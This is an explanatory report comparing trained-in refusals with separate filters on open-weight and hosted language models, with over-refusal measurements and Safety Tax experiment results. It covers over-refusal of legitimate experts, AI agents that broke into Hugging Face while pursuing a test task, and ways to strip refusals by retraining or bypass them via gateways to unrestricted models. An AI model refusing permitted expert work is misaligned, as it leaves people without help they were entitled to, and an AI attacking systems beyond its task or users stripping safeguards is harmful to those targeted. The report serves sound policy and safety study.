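# Safety tuning of open-weight language models: what it costs legitimate experts, and how separate filters compare with trained-in refusals

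## How refusals and filters work, and what public weights change

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, predicting at each step which piece is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model can explain how an intruder takes over a server or how a toxin acts on the body, and the explanation is as useful for preventing such harm as for causing it. Knowledge or work that serves both protection and harm is called dual-use.

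Developers have two main ways to stop a model from helping with harm. One is safety tuning, which trains the model to avoid harmful answers after its main training run. A refusal that the tuned model writes itself is called a trained-in refusal. The other is a filter, a separate system that checks requests or answers and can block or reroute them. Both can over-refuse, which means refusing or blocking a request that deserved an answer. The people most exposed to this are professionals whose daily work resembles the harm, such as virologists, clinicians, and incident responders, who investigate break-ins to computer networks.

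An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline. A hosted model is one that people can use only through its developer's or another provider's servers, via a chat page or a programming interface (API), without getting the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is hosted. Companies also run open-weight models on their own servers for paying customers, but those customers can always download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

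### Training a model to refuse

Safety tuning usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Each text pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, which is a helpful answer for an ordinary prompt and a refusal for a harmful one. The procedure takes the prompt and the first few words of the wanted answer, measures the probability the model gives the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After enough rounds, the opening of a refusal becomes the most probable continuation of a prompt that resembles the harmful ones.

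Making refusals about 5% of the training set is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to earlier experiments cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). The recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. One safety dataset supplies 10,957 of them, according to the list reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

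The helpful examples matter as much as the refusals. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models on refusals alone, as a diagnostic, and within thirty training steps all five had passed 80% refusal on harmless prompts. A model can get every harmful example right by refusing everything, so something in the training has to make that expensive. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the balance as a weighted sum that training tries to make small:

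L = α × (error on harmful prompts paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on benign prompts paired with answers)

With α close to 1, the training cares almost only about refusing. A lower α gives more weight to staying helpful.

A second stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. For a harmful prompt, the refusal is marked better than the harmful reply. For a benign prompt, a helpful answer can be marked better than a refusal, as in some of the pairs built by Zbib and colleagues. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shifts the weights so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) first fine-tune several open models on refusals and benign answers,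 then apply DPO to pairs sampled from the fine-tuned models. Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scoring system rates it higher for helpfulness and lower for harm, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The training data pair prompts with wanted answers but don't explain why a prompt is harmful. The model can therefore learn to associate refusal with anything that recurs in harmful prompts, even if it has nothing to do with the harm. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which paid actors pose as genuine customers. The deceit makes the request harmful, but the training also ties refusal to "can you help me" and "create a video", which appear in the same prompt. Xue and colleagues call such harmless phrases refusal triggers.

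*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes two signals in a prompt, its intent and its surface wording. The two mostly agree in the training data, so a model can do well by relying on wording. But "How do I blow up a balloon?" is a harmless question worded like a harmful one, and one of Kim and Kim's trained models refused it, much as it refused the same question about a house. They partly attribute this to the stock apology that opens most refusals in the training data, because attaching one fixed sentence to hundreds of different harmful prompts encourages the model to rely on surface cues.

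One remedy is to train on matched prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues take a harmful prompt and replace the few words that make it harmful with innocent ones, so that the model is trained to refuse one version of the sentence and answer the other. This helps only where someone has written the pairs, and experts use many words that appear mostly in harmful prompts.

### Putting a filter around the model

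A filter does not change the model's weights. It is usually a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories instead of answering it. A request goes through roughly these steps.

1. The classifier processes the request, together with whatever else the main model is about to read. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists files, web search results and stored memory, and warns that content the user never typed can set off a block.
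2. It returns a score. The open-weight classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the main policy category at stake, a confidence for that category, and any further categories that apply.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold. Below it, the request passes and the main model answers as if no filter existed.
4. Above the threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it to a fallback, a less capable model that answers instead. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests a middle course for doubtful cases, which go to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

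A classifier can also check the answer while the main model is writing it, so a block may come before the first word or partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any text received before the block.

A false negative is a harmful request that the filter lets through, and a false positive is a legitimate request that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter flags. Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more harmful requests but also flag more legitimate ones, and raising it does the reverse. No setting removes both errors as long as some legitimate requests score higher than some harmful ones, and in dual-use fields many do.

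Operators sometimes set a filter to block some benign or low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In a July 2026 account of the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5, Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin". Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Improving the classifier, unlike moving its threshold, can lower false positives without letting more harm through, because a better classifier separates the two groups more cleanly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one attempt, in which the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier to exclude benign uses, generated training data from the new rules, and retrained the classifier. Specialist text remains hard to classify. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the plausible explanation that sorting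 complex technical material can take more understanding of the field than a small classifier has.

Like filters, trained-in refusals involve a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. Zbib and colleagues describe any set-up, with or without a filter, by its operating point, which is the share of harmful prompts and the share of benign prompts it refuses. An operator can shift a filter's operating point by changing its threshold. The closest equivalent for trained-in refusals is the balance of the training data, and changing that means training the model again.

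### One request through both designs

Suppose an intruder has broken into a company's network, and an incident responder has the server's log, a time-stamped record of what ran on the machine. One of the intruder's commands copies stored passwords, another gains administrator rights, another opens a connection to the next machine, and the last few delete traces of the break-in. The responder pastes several hundred lines of the log into a chat window and asks what happened.

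A safety-tuned model with no filter receives the log and the question as a single prompt. The intent is defensive, but nearly all the wording is an attacker's. The responder gets a timeline of the break-in if the model learned to judge requests by intent, and a refusal if it learned to judge them by wording. The model may also give a vague summary that leaves out the commands themselves, which the responder needed. In every case the response is ordinary text from the model, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* accordingly lists refusals of this kind separately from those a classifier causes. The responder can explain the job and ask again, and that explanation becomes part of the next prompt.

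A separate filter can block a request that the model itself would have answered. Under Anthropic's categories for Fable 5, log analysis and incident response are benign, and any block on them is probably a false positive. The same categories list log tampering as a prohibited use, and gaining higher privileges or moving from machine to machine as high-risk uses. The log being analyzed records people doing these things, so the classifier has to distinguish text that contains an attack from a request to carry one out.

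If the score stays under the threshold, the main model answers with its full capability. If the score goes over, the responder gets either no answer or one from the fallback model, with a notice of the switch. The request may also pass at first and fail later, once the answer begins to explain what each command did.

Retrying is awkward under this design because the log, which probably triggered the classifier, stays in the conversation even if the user rewords the question. Anthropic's help page suggests editing the earlier message, but for an incident responder that could mean removing the evidence. For software that uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

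### Worse answers and missing answers

Safety tuning may make the model's answers to the responder worse, which is called capability loss or the "safety tax". The responder may also get no answer, which is called over-refusal. A filter doesn't change the answer to a request it passes, so capability loss in this sense comes only from safety tuning, while either design can cause over-refusal.

Studies do not always separate refusals from wrong answers, since a test that marks a refused question as wrong combines both in one score. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) correctly measures refusals separately from accuracy on answered questions, but it uses the term "safety tax" loosely, for a gap in refusals.

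A simple formula keeps the two costs visible. Take only legitimate requests. Let r be the share that the system refuses and a the accuracy of the answers it does give. Then its usefulness is

U = (1 − r)a

If a fallback model handles the refused share with accuracy b, that share is worth something too:

U = (1 − r)a + rb

The following example uses invented numbers and assumes, for simplicity, that the main model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others.

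| Invented set-up | r | a | b | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 0.80 | none | 0.80 |
| Safety tuning, no filter | 0.15 | 0.76 | none | 0.646 |
| Filter that blocks | 0.10 | 0.80 | none | 0.72 |
| Filter with fallback | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Safety tuning lowers the share of this expert's questions that get a correct answer by 0.154. Refusals account for 0.12 of that, because the tuned model refuses 15% of the questions and the untuned model would have got 80% of those right. The remaining 0.034 comes from slightly worse answers to the other 85%. The filters lower the share by less, but only because the example gives them a low false positive rate. If the blocking filter flagged a little over 19% of legitimate requests instead of 10%, it would no longer do better than safety tuning.

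The formula is crude in ways that matter for experts. It scores a refusal and a wrong answer equally, at zero, though a clinician may well prefer a refusal to a confident mistake. Real systems also don't refuse at random, and if they refuse the hardest questions, a overstates how well the model does because it covers only the questions that were left. b is likely to be low where an expert needs it to be high, because the developer picks a fallback model that is weak in the dangerous field. Anthropic, for example, routes flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 because Opus 5 has less biological capability. The fallback model also has its own safeguards, and b has to count its refusals as failures. Finally, U covers only legitimate requests, so it leaves out the harm that a safeguard prevents.

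### What changes when the weights are public

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's or provider's servers, where the filter runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on a machine they choose and decides whether to use a filter at all. Developers can publish a filter alongside the model. OpenAI, for example, offers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that sorts content by a policy the deployer writes, and a hospital or software company might have good reason to use it. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch off an external safeguard. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models.

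When a model's weights are released, its trained-in refusals come with them, as does any loss of capability from safety tuning. An incident responder who runs a safety-tuned open-weight model locally avoids the classifier and the fallback, but still has to deal with any refusals that remain from training.

The downloader can also change that boundary by retraining the model. The fine-tuning that taught it to refuse works just as well for teaching it to answer. A security team could use this to stop the model from refusing requests involving its logs, and an attacker could use it to remove refusals altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that retraining on harmful examples can disable safeguards. The effort required varies with the safeguard. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need substantial computing power and skill to run or retrain, which at first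 limits who can do this, but that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for others to download.

The developer also loses the means to correct a mistake. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies keep working whatever OpenAI does. A developer also cannot monitor how people use those copies or treat one user differently from another. Trusted access, a programme that gives verified users a model with fewer restrictions, therefore cannot control a model whose weights are already public, because everyone has the same file.

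The developer of an open-weight model can control only the measures applied before release. Besides safety tuning, these include data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Data filtering leaves no refusal to remove, but like safety tuning, it can make the model less useful to an honest virologist. In the formula, this would lower a on the topics the developer removed and leave r unchanged.

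## Three positions on where safeguards should sit

Developers disagree about how much restraint to build into a model before they publish its weights. One view is that the developer should tune the model lightly and leave filtering to the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the model to use. Another is that the developer should train refusals into the weights, because a deployer can skip the filter. OpenAI and Anthropic take a third position on the most dangerous capabilities. They prefer to keep these on hosted models and loosen the safeguards only for professionals whose identity they have checked.

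Companies can mix these positions. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to refuse, and it gives verified security staff a less restricted hosted model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, also lists OpenAI as a late signer of a July 2026 industry letter defending open weights. Meta tunes its Llama models for safety and publishes filters to use with them. The positions are easier to understand as answers for a particular model and danger, and nearly everyone who holds one accepts part of the case for the others.

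### Tune lightly and let the deployer filter

The model builder Eric Hartford made an early and blunt version of this case in 2023, when releasing versions of several open models that refused far less than the originals. *Uncensored Models*, the accompanying essay, argued that a model on its owner's machine should do what the owner wants, just as a toaster does: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." The essay also listed legitimate uses that refusals obstruct, such as writing a novel with murderers in it or asking out of curiosity how a bomb works.

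The engineering argument has lasted best. Hartford wanted "composable alignment", in which each group of users adds the restrictions it chooses, and this requires a model without someone else's restrictions already built in. A filter can only remove answers, so it cannot restore one that the model refuses to write. A hospital that starts from a permissive model can make its system as strict as it likes, but one that starts from a heavily tuned model has to retrain the weights before its clinicians can get anything more.

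The appeal to ownership is weaker. Hartford answers worries about harm by saying that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are for what they do with a knife. That answer is adequate only as long as a model can help someone do about as much damage as a knife can. Hartford also did not want every model uncensored, and called resistance to dangerous questions "unarguably a good thing for popular, public-facing AI bots".

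Nous Research, which retrains open models and publishes them under the name Hermes, turned similar ideas into a product line. Its Hermes 3 models, made from Meta's Llama 3.1, adopt whatever world view the deployer writes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability* quotes the technical report's claim that the models contain no "latent thoughtcrime". Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* gives the goal for the next generation as "open, steerable" models that users can align to their own values. The company's announcement calls these models "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned", where "neutrally" means that the deployer chooses the values.

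Nous also wrote RefusalBench, which tests whether a model helps with requests that other models commonly refuse. Hermes 4 scored higher on it than the popular open and closed models. The score measures willingness to help, but it doesn't show whether the help was any good or whether all of those requests deserved it.

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), released with Llama 3.1, sets out a milder and more detailed version of this position. It describes an approach that "puts the developer in the driver seat". By "developer", Meta means a company building a product on Llama, which this report calls the deployer.

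Meta thinks there is an unavoidable trade-off between stopping bad requests and answering good ones. Suppose a company's content policy forbids help with scams, and a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works. The model can decline, which is the safest and least useful reply, or it can explain in full. A stricter setting might also block a question about protecting oneself from identity theft. Meta would let the company decide much of this balance, since it knows its own audience. A word that is sexually suggestive in one product may be an ordinary medical term in another. Meta adds that some early safety measures "can be detrimental to the performance and safety of the model", and that some risks are better handled later, in the product.

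Llama 3.1 therefore came with default safety settings that deployers could change, and with separate filters. Llama Guard 3 classifies prompts and answers by type of hazard, Prompt Guard screens for attempts to manipulate the model through its input, and Code Shield screens for insecure code. Meta kept this division for Llama 4. The model card, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, describes large language models as "not designed to be deployed in isolation", and Meta's *Developer Use Guide* again covers safeguards at both levels. Meta also safety-tuned Llama itself before release, and advised anyone starting from the untuned version to do the same.

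In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commercial hosted models refused to process the attack logs, so the security team analyzed them on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes the chief executive, Clément Delangue: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Part of Delangue's point is that a team in the middle of an incident cannot be held up by a tool that refuses to examine malicious code or a provider that flags its account. He also told Forlini that attackers respect no guardrails, so defenders "need the same capabilities".

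Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a second reason for running the model privately, unrelated to refusals. The attacker's data and the credentials in the logs never left the company's own systems. The disclosure is also more measured than much of the commentary that followed it. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but adds, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A company could follow that advice and still use hosted models for everything else. The episode also doesn't settle how heavily developers should tune open weights, since the provider's filter doesn't apply to a private copy, however heavily it is tuned.

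Delangue also makes a wider argument about what governments should regulate, summed up in his slogan "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars". According to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, weights are the steel in this analogy, hosted programming interfaces are the engines, and finished applications are the cars. Weights alone have no user and no interface. Restricting them would hurt laboratories that adapt open models to rare diseases, and safety researchers who can audit a model only because its weights are public. Providers of hosted interfaces, by contrast, have contracts with their customers and can watch for abuse. Employment, health and consumer law already cover many applications.

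The Next Web calls the argument self-serving, since Hugging Face distributes the layer that Delangue wants left alone. The steel analogy also doesn't fit people who download a capable model and run it at home. Steel has to pass through a car maker, who can crash-test the car before anyone drives it, but these people set up and use the model themselves, with no separate manufacturer to test it first.

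According to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), Delangue told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the main danger is a handful of private companies' monopoly over powerful models, rather than the power of the models.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, turns the complaint into a plan for security teams. Its essay uses "safety penalty" for the time a team loses when a hosted model refuses to unpack malware or explain a working exploit. The term refers to over-refusal, whereas "safety tax" refers to worse answers. Talos wants safeguards, but holds that they "should be under the control of the organization itself", partly because a provider can change its policy or update its model without notice and break a team's workflow.

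The Talos essay describes several ways for a team to work around a hosted model's refusals. The team can host a model itself, or rent capacity from a provider that adds no filter of its own. It can also keep using a hosted model and set up a gateway that passes refused prompts to a smaller, unrestricted model that the team controls. Talos also suggests that an industry could fund and jointly govern a shared model.

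Each of these options has practical difficulties. Buying the chips can take months, few security teams employ people who can run a large model, and the members of a shared scheme would have to agree on rules for its use. Cisco Talos also concedes that guardrails make sense in ordinary business and can help control AI agents. It urges teams to measure how often their models refuse, but reports no refusal rate of its own.

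### Train refusals into the weights

Whoever deploys an open-weight model can choose not to run a separate filter. A company that serves the public has good reasons to run one, but someone who downloads a model to cause harm will not. Removing a trained-in refusal at least takes a deliberate step. OpenAI trains gpt-oss to refuse, and Google does the same with the chat versions of its open-weight Gemma models, although both companies also publish filters.

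Defaults matter for careless deployers as much as for malicious ones. Meta says deployers should write a content policy, attack their own system to find its weaknesses, filter in every language their users speak, and keep reviewing complaints. A hospital's software department might manage all of that, but a two-person start-up might not, and its users would then get the model's default behavior.

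In 2023 many builders of open models trained them on answers generated by ChatGPT, including its refusals. Hartford says Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM all picked up restrictions this way, "like a big brother teaching little brother". Hartford meant this as a complaint, and a fair one, because needless refusals spread by the same route as useful ones. But it is also good evidence that one developer's choices shaped a generation of models that other people built.

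The other main reason for putting refusals in the weights is that the main model usually interprets context better than a classifier, even when both can read the same log and conversation. The main model can also decline one part of a request and help with the rest, whereas a filter can block the request or reroute it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a request for a working exploit against a known software flaw. If the filter catches the request, the user sees a notice that the chat was flagged and a suggestion to rephrase it or apply for authorisation. If the request reaches the default model, the model declines to write the exploit but offers a scanner for vulnerable versions, rules for searching logs, and documentation that leaves out the exploit details. A defender might get a good deal of work done with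 the model's reply. GPT-5.5 is hosted, but a developer could train an open-weight model to respond the same way.

Some prominent advocates of open models accept part of this case. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that there is only so much anyone can do to make a hammer safe, and that the emphasis should be on responsible use. But he grants that "Guardrails on LLMs do have a place", and wants models to refuse detailed instructions for hurting oneself or others, or for clearly criminal acts. Few people on any side would object to those refusals. The disagreement is over dual-use requests, the kind that virologists and incident responders make in their daily work.

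Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, believes that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for cyberdefence, The Stack reports. But in a September 2026 article for the *Financial Times*, Wolf also concluded from the breach of Hugging Face that the training inside models needs repair. According to the Chinese summary by 鲍, *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, Wolf describes three layers of defence: isolated test environments, guardrails that monitor behaviour, and alignment training that makes a model decline harmful instructions. When the two outer layers failed, the training was not enough by itself. Wolf warns that without a fix, developers are only adding armour around a rotten core. Hugging Face has since formed a team to work on the safety and alignment of open models. Wolf's concern is broader than refusals, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test task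 and no user had asked them to attack it. Still, it is striking that a leader of the open-model camp says safety has to come from inside the model.

Supporters of built-in refusals also need a reason not to rely on data filtering instead. One reason, according to Meta, is that a model that has seen too little unsafe material may fail to recognise it later, which makes safety tuning less effective.

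The most serious objection is that attackers can use other models. Cisco Talos observes that they seldom need to strip the safety training out of a model, because they can "just pick a model that doesn't refuse them". If Talos is right, one developer's refusals protect the public only to the extent that the developer's model is better than the permissive models available. That could be a lot of protection if the model is well ahead of the rest, but it is close to none for a middling model, whose legitimate users still have to put up with the refusals.

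### Restrict by person

Neither a filter nor a trained-in refusal can verify who the user is. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may send the same request as an attacker. Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, so a model that refuses less often when users state that job will also refuse less often for attackers who make the same claim.

OpenAI gathers the missing information outside the conversation. In February 2026, it launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes such models as a large help to defenders and a source of new risks. The programme therefore applies baseline safeguards to everyone and gives defenders wider access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026)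 says that capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

In its May 2026 announcement, OpenAI bases trust on who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have authorisation. It cannot reliably determine any of these from the text of a prompt. Verified users of GPT-5.5 still cannot get help with stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI also trained a more permissive variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group that does jobs such as authorised penetration testing. The company did not expect this first version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the smaller group mostly gains fewer refusals.

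OpenAI expects to broaden access to the technology as its methods for checking identity and monitoring misuse improve. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) names "democratized access" among its principles and announces an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI also describes making defensive tools available to trusted people across society.

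All this depends on keeping the model hosted. Writing for Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that public weights are a concern because developers can hardly enforce safeguards on them or see how people use them, and cannot withdraw them after release. The industry letter that OpenAI had signed prompted his piece. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google among the other signatories, and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

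The signatories wrote that "Relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", since closed models can also be breached and misused. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected two of its claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei offered biology as a counterexample to the second claim. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In software, by contrast, a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it before anyone exploits it. The case for open access may therefore be much weaker in virology than in software security. However, Amodei presents the biological asymmetry as a worry and wants rigorous testing to settle the matter.

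Amodei also writes that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one possible way to make open weights safer.

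Those who favour private copies have good replies. Verification takes time, and a company may not realise it needs access until a break-in is under way. A verified user of a hosted model still has to send the attack data, perhaps including live passwords, to another company. The provider also still decides who counts as a defender. Delangue wants the capabilities in everyone's hands, "not just the biggest companies", and the firms endorsing OpenAI's programme in its May announcement include large companies such as Intel and Cisco. But OpenAI does admit individual researchers and open-source maintainers, so this worry is about how well a programme reaches small organisations rather than about the principle of verifying users.

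Cisco's chief security officer praises GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's announcement as a way to speed up incident investigation, while the company's researchers at Cisco Talos warn security teams not to depend on a hosted model that can refuse their requests. Using the hosted model for routine work and keeping a private one for emergencies would satisfy both views.

Most of these organisations defend positions on principle that also benefit their businesses. Hugging Face makes its money from open models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to hosted ones, and Ng accuses proprietary developers of stoking fear to win favourable regulation. Amodei denies that protecting Anthropic's business was ever the aim. Outsiders cannot easily verify these motives, and knowing them would not settle the dispute, which is mostly about matters of fact.

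### Five questions that divide the positions

1. **Does safety tuning make a model less capable?** If it does, everyone who downloads the model pays, including people who never ask about anything dangerous, and the case for light tuning becomes much stronger. If the loss is small or avoidable, the complaint against trained-in refusals shrinks to the refusals themselves.

2. **How often do safety-tuned models refuse legitimate experts?** One blocked investigation at Hugging Face proves that a lockout can happen at a bad moment. It gives no rate. An occasional refusal that a user can overcome by explaining the job is a nuisance, but a model that turns away a large share of a virologist's questions is of little use to a virologist.

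3. **Do separate filters make fewer mistakes than trained-in refusals?** Advocates of light tuning point out that deployers can adjust a filter, which is true, but an adjustable filter can still be a bad one. The fair comparison looks at how many legitimate requests each design blocks when both stop the same share of harmful ones.

4. **Which safeguards survive the release of the weights?** If stripping out refusals is cheap and leaves the model intact, they mainly burden honest users who do not bother to remove them. If some safeguards hold up against a determined team, developers have a reason to build them in even at some cost to experts.

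5. **Does vetting work?** A programme has to admit the small clinic and the freelance security researcher, do so quickly enough to be useful, and keep out impostors and stolen accounts. The more often it fails at the first two, the stronger the case for letting experts run a model of their own. Failures at keeping people out weaken the claim that dangerous capabilities are safer behind a provider's servers.

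## Whether safety tuning makes a model less capable

Safety tuning can make a model's answers worse, and in some published experiments the damage looks severe. The largest losses come from crude training on fairly small open models. With more careful training, researchers have taught similar models to refuse while losing only a few points, often one or two, on the same kinds of test. Evidence from medicine, law and finance is more limited, and evidence for virology and incident response is mostly indirect.

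A score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) normally corresponds to U in the earlier formula, so it can drop because the model refuses questions as well as because it has lost ability. The main studies either measure over-refusal on a separate set of prompts or don't measure it at all, so readers have to work out for themselves how much of a lower score is lost ability.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues with the first study of an "alignment tax", the possibility that a model tuned to behave well is weaker than the raw model it came from. The term "safety tax" came later, from work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The working helps them solve hard problems, and safety tuning can damage it too.

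### The Safety Tax experiments

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. Other teams had made all three from the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, by training it on different sets of worked solutions. That training made the models better at hard problems but also more willing to help with harm. Huang and colleagues then safety-tuned each model and compared its performance before and after.

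The researchers used two safety datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and matching refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the reasoning before each refusal is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" They sampled the other set from SafeChain, an existing dataset with several paragraphs of reasoning before each refusal, covering why someone might ask and what harm could follow. They trained for five passes over the data and allowed every weight in the model to change. Training on DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight H200 chips.

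The ability tests were AIME24 (30 problems from a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). For safety, Huang and colleagues put 1,000 harmful questions to each model and had a classifier judge the answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent:

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
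|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then tuned on DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then tuned on SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.91 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.64 points, so the tuned model did worse than the original model had before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Part of that smaller loss could be chance, because the drop from 40% to 30% on AIME24 amounts to only three problems.

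For the other two models, Huang and colleagues give ability scores on GPQA only. DirectRefusal lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 55.56% to 40.40% and LIMO's from 49.49% to 34.85%, while harmful answers fell to 6.30% and 1.20% respectively. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by about one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.70% to 42.10%. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.50% to 30.50%.

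### Wrong answers or missing answers

Huang and colleagues did not count how many benchmark questions their tuned models refused. The number may well be high, since both safety sets contained only harmful questions, and the models that Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone soon refused most harmless prompts.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, later used DirectRefusal on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and report a related problem in an appendix. The standard program for coding tests began each answer for the model with a phrase announcing a Python script. As a result, a heavily tuned model wrote code in cases where it would often have refused, while a reasoning model skipped its reasoning and did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that this is why SafeChain's creators had reported better coding scores after safety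 tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the phrase, which made their test fairer, but the test now counts every refusal as a failure to write working code.

Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on the smaller s1.1-7B, and its average score over four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They also ran XSTest, a set of harmless prompts worded to look dangerous. The original model refused none of them, and the tuned model refused about half. Nobody reported the refusal rate on the benchmarks, which may have been much lower because mathematics questions don't look dangerous.

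Another of their datasets, R1-ACT, gives a stronger hint. In 859 of its 959 examples, the model reasons that a request is harmful and then leaves the answer blank. After training on it, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score about 10%. A model that reasons badly but still picks an option should not do much worse than guessing, so many answers were probably missing or unreadable. Some responses may also have exceeded Xie and colleagues' limit of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning and answer combined.

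At least some of the loss is real, though. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word beginning with f, and it found one. Instead of refusing, the version tuned on SafeChain reasoned at length and concluded that no such word existed.

The size of the loss also varies between experiments. Xie and colleagues tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the same number of passes through the data as Huang and colleagues. The model's GPQA score fell to 35.4%, almost exactly the earlier figure, but its MATH500 score fell only to 74.4%, compared with 48.8% in the original experiment. Tiansheng Huang worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the difference. The loss of 30.91 points is best read as one result from a harsh procedure.

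### Why the training might do damage

Fine-tuning trains a model on every word of an example, so examples written by another model push it towards that model's phrasing and working habits. Xie and colleagues believe this mismatch between the two models causes most of the loss in capability.

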